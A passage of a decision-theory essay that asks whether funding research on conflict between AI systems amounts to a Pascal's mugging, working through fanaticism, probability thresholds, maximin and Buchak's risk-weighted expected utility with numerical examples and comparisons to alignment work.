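If the funder knew every probability in the case for conflict work exactly, shaky estimates and the optimizer's curse would no longer be concerns. A skeptic could still object that enormous stakes shouldn't settle the matter when the chance of affecting them is tiny.

Take two projects that cost the same. Option A lowers the chance of a harm of size 1 by one in a million. Option B lowers the chance of a harm a million times worse by one in ten billion. Their expected values are

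A: 1 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000001

B: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

B's expected value is 100 times A's, though B almost certainly changes nothing. A will probably change nothing either, but a million projects like A would prevent one harm on average. With a million projects like B, the chance that any of them achieved anything would be only about 1 in 10,000.

### Pascal's mugging

In a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky took this kind of reasoning to an extreme. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

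The stranger is almost certainly lying. But standard formal versions of Occam's razor assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions, and "3^^^^3 people" is a short description. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks, so the expected deaths outweigh anything else five dollars could do. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that an AI that took it literally would neglect everything on Earth because of such threats. The hardware-builder could also threaten such an AI just by claiming to have the hardware.

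*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At those odds, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

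Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists more successfully. The mugger first offers to repay him ten times over, then 2,000 times over. Pascal replies that the larger payment is much less likely because he doubts the man has that much money. This defence works whenever the probability falls faster than the promised reward grows.

The same test applies to AI conflict, though nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the scale of suffering grows. Suppose suffering ten times as great is always twenty times less likely. Each step up in scale then adds half as much expected harm as the step before, and all the larger scales together only double the total. But if suffering ten times as great is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the largest war anyone can imagine accounts for most of the expected harm.

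Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to follow such calculations however small the probabilities become. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that for any certain benefit, however large, and any chance of success, however tiny, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better. In the paper's example, $2,000 could either buy bednets that are sure to save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10^100.

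### Whether an s-risk of 1% is Pascalian

telofy's guesses imply a 1 to 9% chance of an s-risk, which is nothing like one in 10 quadrillion. But the same post shows how far the stakes can take over. Leaving probabilities aside, telofy thought that work on s-risks beat other work on existential risks by a factor of 10^12, once you combine how bad the problem is, how tractable it is and how few people work on it. It therefore hardly mattered to telofy whether s-risks were ten times less likely than extinction.

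With a factor of a trillion, hardly any other consideration can affect the ranking either. Suppose skeptics had five good objections, each making the case for s-risk work 100 times weaker than telofy believed. Together they would weaken it by a factor of 10^10, and s-risk work would still be ahead by a factor of 100. No realistic discovery about how AIs bargain could change that. telofy admitted that other people would arrive at a different factor, so the ranking depends heavily on a number that one person reached by introspection.

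Proponents who believe in a 1% chance don't need the trillion figure, though. Suppose again that misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that the same money would reduce either risk by the same proportion. The table shows how bad astronomical suffering would have to be for conflict work to be the better use of that money.

| Chance of astronomical suffering from AI conflict | How many times worse than extinction it must be |
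|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 400 |
| 1 in a million | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion |

Someone can accept the top row without being a fanatic. People have good reason to take 1% risks seriously, though they often don't. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and in which many considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He thinks these reactions are plainly foolish, and that seems right.

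However, the 1% has to be the probability of suffering on the same scale as the harm it is multiplied by. A war in which one side carries out threats by tormenting a billion simulated minds might be 1% likely, but a war that fills a galaxy with such minds also requires space settlement, digital minds that can feel, and a vast amount of hardware. Multiplying the probability of the smaller war by the badness of the larger one makes the argument Pascalian, even though it looks like an ordinary expected-value calculation.

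### The chance of making a difference

A risk can be large while any one person's chance of averting it is tiny. Suppose astronomical suffering from AI conflict is 1% likely, and the fifty or so people who work on s-risks could together reduce that risk by a thousandth. They would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster, and if they all contributed equally, each would have a 1 in 5 million chance.

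A skeptic would assign lower probabilities. If there is an even chance that several powerful AIs will exist, a 1 in 10 chance that they fight, and a 1 in 100 chance that the fighting produces astronomical suffering, the probability of the disaster is 1 in 2,000. The group's chance of preventing it falls to 1 in 2 million, and each member's to 1 in 100 million.

People often act on small probabilities like these. Robert Wiblin, quoted in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, puts the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He says he has never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it offers a small chance of a large benefit. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also compares work on such causes to voting.

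A skeptic who calls conflict research Pascalian because one person's contribution is so unlikely to matter would have to say nearly the same about alignment research. If misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and 500 alignment researchers could together remove a thousandth of that risk, each has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of making the difference. That is only twice the chance for each conflict researcher if conflict brings a 1% risk.

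But the comparison with elections makes both fields look better grounded in evidence than they are. Wiblin based his range on vote totals and the number of campaigners, whereas there is no record of earlier AI wars from which to estimate how often research prevents one. Dylan Matthews, the journalist whose article prompted the response, made a similar complaint after attending a conference where people defended work on AI risk however small its chance of success. He doubted that anyone could tell a chance of 10^-15 from one of 10^-50. The response argues that being uncertain about a probability is no reason to think it tiny. That is correct, but one commenter replied that uncertainty doesn't show the probability is large enough either, and that the value of a $1,000 donation depends on whether it is.

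A volunteer also knows which candidate a vote helps, whereas conflict research can backfire, which shrinks its expected benefit. If a project that makes a difference has a 60% chance of preventing a disaster and a 40% chance of causing an equally bad one, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it could only help. A 1 in 5 million chance of making a difference is then worth no more than a 1 in 25 million chance with no risk of backfiring.

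An analogy with seatbelts may not justify conflict research, because drivers take thousands of trips, while there may be only one period in which AI systems first become able to destroy one another. A seatbelt is very unlikely to save your life on any particular drive. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical, because it's part of a commitment that reduces a larger overall risk. It doesn't follow that we should make any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff.

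So conflict research isn't a Pascal's mugging if the probabilities are anything like these. Even the skeptic's one in 100 million is 100 million times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. The case for conflict research could still become a mugging if its proponents stopped defending their probabilities and relied on the stakes alone. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who does this, using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential where Bostrom's mugger used magic.

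### Accepting fanaticism

If the probabilities turned out to be tiny, proponents could accept fanaticism. Fanaticism seems absurd, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story about a deathbed to show that the alternatives are surprisingly bad too.

God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he offers 100 years, again cutting the chance of working by 0.1%. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. The ticket fails, and you die that night.

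Every theory has at least one of three unwelcome implications. If it is reckless, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical, the final ticket is better than the first. If it is timid, at least one trade is not worth making, because no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The third possibility is that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

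Beckstead and Thomas also describe a version with suffering, which is closer to the case for conflict work. Suppose you start with less than one chance in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. Each trade cuts the suffering to a tenth and makes it only about 0.1% more likely. If you take every trade, you end up certain to suffer for a year, though at the start you would almost surely not have suffered at all. If you refuse one, you let a tiny difference in probability outweigh an enormous reduction in suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially strongly against refusing, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less after many years of it. This helps proponents of conflict work, because the simplest way for a skeptic to limit the stakes would be to cap how bad an outcome can be.

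A limit on how bad things can get also has a strange consequence. Vast suffering in a distant galaxy could bring the universe so close to that limit that preventing astronomical suffering here would hardly matter. Wilkinson similarly argues that if our ranking of two gambles depends on how much good the world already contains, we may need to learn how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding what to do today. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he later defended this argument against two critics.

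Even so, a limit would make the dispute much more manageable. Suppose nothing can be more than 100 times as bad as extinction, and a given sum would remove a thousandth of either risk. If astronomical suffering from conflict is 1% likely, spending the money on conflict does up to five times as much good as spending it on alignment to reduce a 20% risk of extinction. If that suffering is only 1 in 2,000 likely, alignment does at least four times as much good as conflict. The ranking would then depend on questions that researchers can investigate, such as how often AIs would settle instead of fighting.

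Accepting fanaticism removes the limit, but it doesn't make AI conflict the top priority. Option B's expected value was 100 times option A's. Suppose option C lowers the chance of a harm of size 10^20 by one in 10^20. Its expected value is 1, or 10,000 times B's, so a fanatic should drop B and fund C. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given a few weak assumptions, anyone reckless must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite one, and that the same problem arises for infinite harms. A fanatic about suffering should therefore look for ways suffering might be infinite, and a war between two AIs over one solar system is unlikely to be the best candidate.

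### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

An older idea, suggested by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, which argues that people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death.

One of his reasons is that people live only once and don't get enough chances for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that this may be right for decisions about your own life, but that many people make moral decisions, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value across a long series of choices.

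These replies work best when the gambles succeed or fail independently, but projects to prevent AI conflict don't. If a single AI takes over, or if AIs settle all their disputes, every conflict researcher's project will have been unnecessary. The series also seems too short for gambles like option B, which would succeed on average only once in about ten billion independent attempts.

A threshold, however, only helps if we know what to apply it to. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. Astronomical suffering from AI conflict might have a probability of 1 in 2,000, so it counts. But we could divide it into a hundred kinds of war between different AIs over different resources, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000. If we then apply the threshold to each kind separately, we ignore the whole danger just because of how we divided it.

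Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes, except to break ties. With the same threshold, we would ignore the worst futures up to a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. If astronomical suffering has a probability of 1%, we would ignore the worst hundredth of the futures that contain it. At 1 in 2,000, we would ignore the worst fifth, and at 1 in 20,000, we would ignore all of them.

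This rule depends on the total probability of outcomes at least that bad, whatever causes them. Near misses in alignment, the skeptic's best rival explanation of where s-risks come from, could therefore bring conflict back into consideration. If near misses made equally terrible futures 1% likely, most futures with that much suffering would lie above the threshold, including those that result from AI conflict.

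The repaired rule still gives odd results near the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a slightly smaller chance of galaxy-wide torture would count for less than a slightly larger chance of a stubbed toe. Work on AI conflict would seem immensely valuable until it reduced the risk to the threshold, and nearly worthless after that. The rule also still allows gambles with odds just above the threshold, which seem almost as reckless as those just below it.

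The threshold can also be applied either to the disaster or to one's own chance of preventing it. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) examines whether ignoring tiny probabilities undermines the case for putting the far future first. She says in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that it doesn't. A critic could object that each individual has at most a negligible chance of preventing extinction. According to *Summary*, a forum post on the paper, she replies that we should consider what we can achieve together. For example, spending $1 billion on AI safety might plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, an estimate she considers conservative.

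This makes a large difference to conflict research. With a threshold of one in a million, each researcher's one chance in 5 million is too small to count, while the group's one in 100,000 is large enough. On the skeptic's figures, even the group's chance is below the threshold. Using the group's chance is awkward for anyone who values an action only for the difference that action itself makes. It also leaves open who belongs to the group, and almost any project can pass the threshold if the group is large enough.

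### Giving up on the calculation

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a more relaxed view in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas. He thinks people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for nearly all of history. On this view, we don't need a formula that handles both the devil's first trade and his last.

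This would free a skeptic from having to name a threshold, and it would take away telofy's trillion. But it doesn't show that conflict is unimportant. Someone who thinks astronomical suffering has a 1% chance of happening and would be much worse than extinction could want people to work on preventing it without multiplying probabilities by stakes. If two people disagree about whether the calculation already breaks down at one chance in 5 million, Schwitzgebel's view gives them no general way to settle it.

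### Preparing for the worst

People who worry about s-risks sometimes speak as though the worst outcome should take priority simply because it is the worst. Decision theorists have a similar rule, maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. It is appealing here because it doesn't use probabilities, so nobody has to estimate how likely AIs are to fight.

Maximin gives us no reason to favor work on AI conflict. Suppose a funder can support conflict research, support alignment research, or do nothing. Astronomical suffering remains possible in all three cases, so all three have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. This would be true even if conflict research cut the risk from 50% to one in a billion.

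If conflict research has any chance of creating a worse outcome than was possible before, maximin counts against it. For example, research on binding commitments might, in some far-fetched future, let a threatener carry out a larger threat than it otherwise could. If permanently stopping AI development would rule out the worst outcome, maximin would rank that above any research, no matter what else was lost.

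Proponents could instead try to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible and consider everything else only to break ties. This rule can favour conflict research, but it depends on probabilities, which maximin avoids. It is also more extreme than fanaticism, because following it would mean accepting human extinction to lower the chance of the worst outcome by one in 10^100.

### Being averse to risk

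A milder approach gives bad outcomes more weight without ignoring the rest. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory on which people can rationally care more about what happens if things go badly than about what happens if they go well. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, its value is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious person, Rhoda, uses r(p) = p². A bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 50, but Rhoda values it at 0.5² × 100 = 25.

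Now suppose a disaster of size S has probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. Rhoda values this prospect at

−S + (1 − q)² × S = −S × (2q − q²)

When q is small, this is almost exactly −2qS, so Rhoda gives rare disasters about twice their usual weight. This strengthens the case for reducing the chance of the worst futures, but probably by less than proponents hope, because she also gives extra weight to a 20% risk of extinction. If astronomical suffering is 1% likely, it must be more than 20 times as bad as extinction for conflict work to come out ahead under ordinary expected value, and more than about 16 times as bad under Rhoda's weighting.

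A much more cautious person, with r(p) = p^10, would need it to be only about 3.5 times as bad. But in Buchak's coin toss, that person would choose a tenth of a unit for certain over an even chance of 100, and few people are that cautious about anything else.

Buchak's theory needs probabilities as much as ordinary expected utility theory does, and it doesn't prevent fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough prize still makes up for any reduction in its probability, unless there is a limit on how much value an outcome can have. When the gamble involves a disaster, Rhoda gives more weight to tiny probabilities than most people do.

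Risk aversion could even lead a funder away from conflict work. A funder who fears a terrible future has reason to reduce the worst risks, but one who fears achieving nothing has reason to choose a project that is more likely to work. If a funder like Rhoda cares only about the difference her own money makes, she values option A at (1/1,000,000)² × 1 = 10^-12 and option B at (1/10,000,000,000)² × 1,000,000 = 10^-14. She therefore values A 100 times more than B, although B's expected value is 100 times higher.

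The funder's preference would be understandable, but it is hard to defend as concern for others. The people and other minds who might suffer need the risk to be low, and it doesn't matter to them whether she was likely to be the one who lowered it.

### Giving suffering extra weight

Someone can give suffering extra weight without being cautious about risk. Maximin and Buchak's theory concern how to choose under uncertainty once we know how good or bad each outcome would be. The view that an hour of agony outweighs a hundred hours of equally intense happiness is about how bad the outcomes are, so someone who holds it can still use ordinary expected value.

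If the probabilities are reasonably high, this is enough to support a good deal of work on AI conflict without anyone having to act on a one-in-a-trillion chance. Suppose someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally thinks that a future full of suffering would be only twice as bad as extinction, because extinction would also prevent an enormous amount of happiness. On the figures used above, with a 1% chance of that future, they should put alignment first. If they gave suffering ten times as much weight, the future full of suffering could become about 20 times as bad as extinction, and the two causes would have equal priority.

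The example assumes that extinction is still as bad as before. Someone who puts suffering first may also think that losing future happiness matters less, or that extinction would prevent some suffering. Either belief would strengthen the case for conflict work relative to preventing extinction, though alignment research could still be worth funding because it also prevents s-risks.

But extra weight for suffering raises the value of preventing every kind of s-risk, so it can't show that conflict should come first among them. It doesn't help in a comparison with suffering that exists today, either. Suppose one donation would certainly prevent 1 unit of agony now, and another would have one chance in ten billion of preventing a trillion units in a future war between AIs. The second donation prevents 100 times as much agony in expectation, and giving agony extra weight multiplies both amounts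 equally, so the ratio stays the same. The donor still has to decide whether to act on such a small probability.

Some people go further and hold that extreme suffering is infinitely bad, so no amount of happiness or milder suffering could outweigh it. On that view, any chance of extreme suffering, however small, takes precedence over everything that doesn't involve it. This is a much stronger claim than saying suffering matters more than happiness, and it leaves people who accept it vulnerable to the mugger again, because the mugger would only have to threaten torture.
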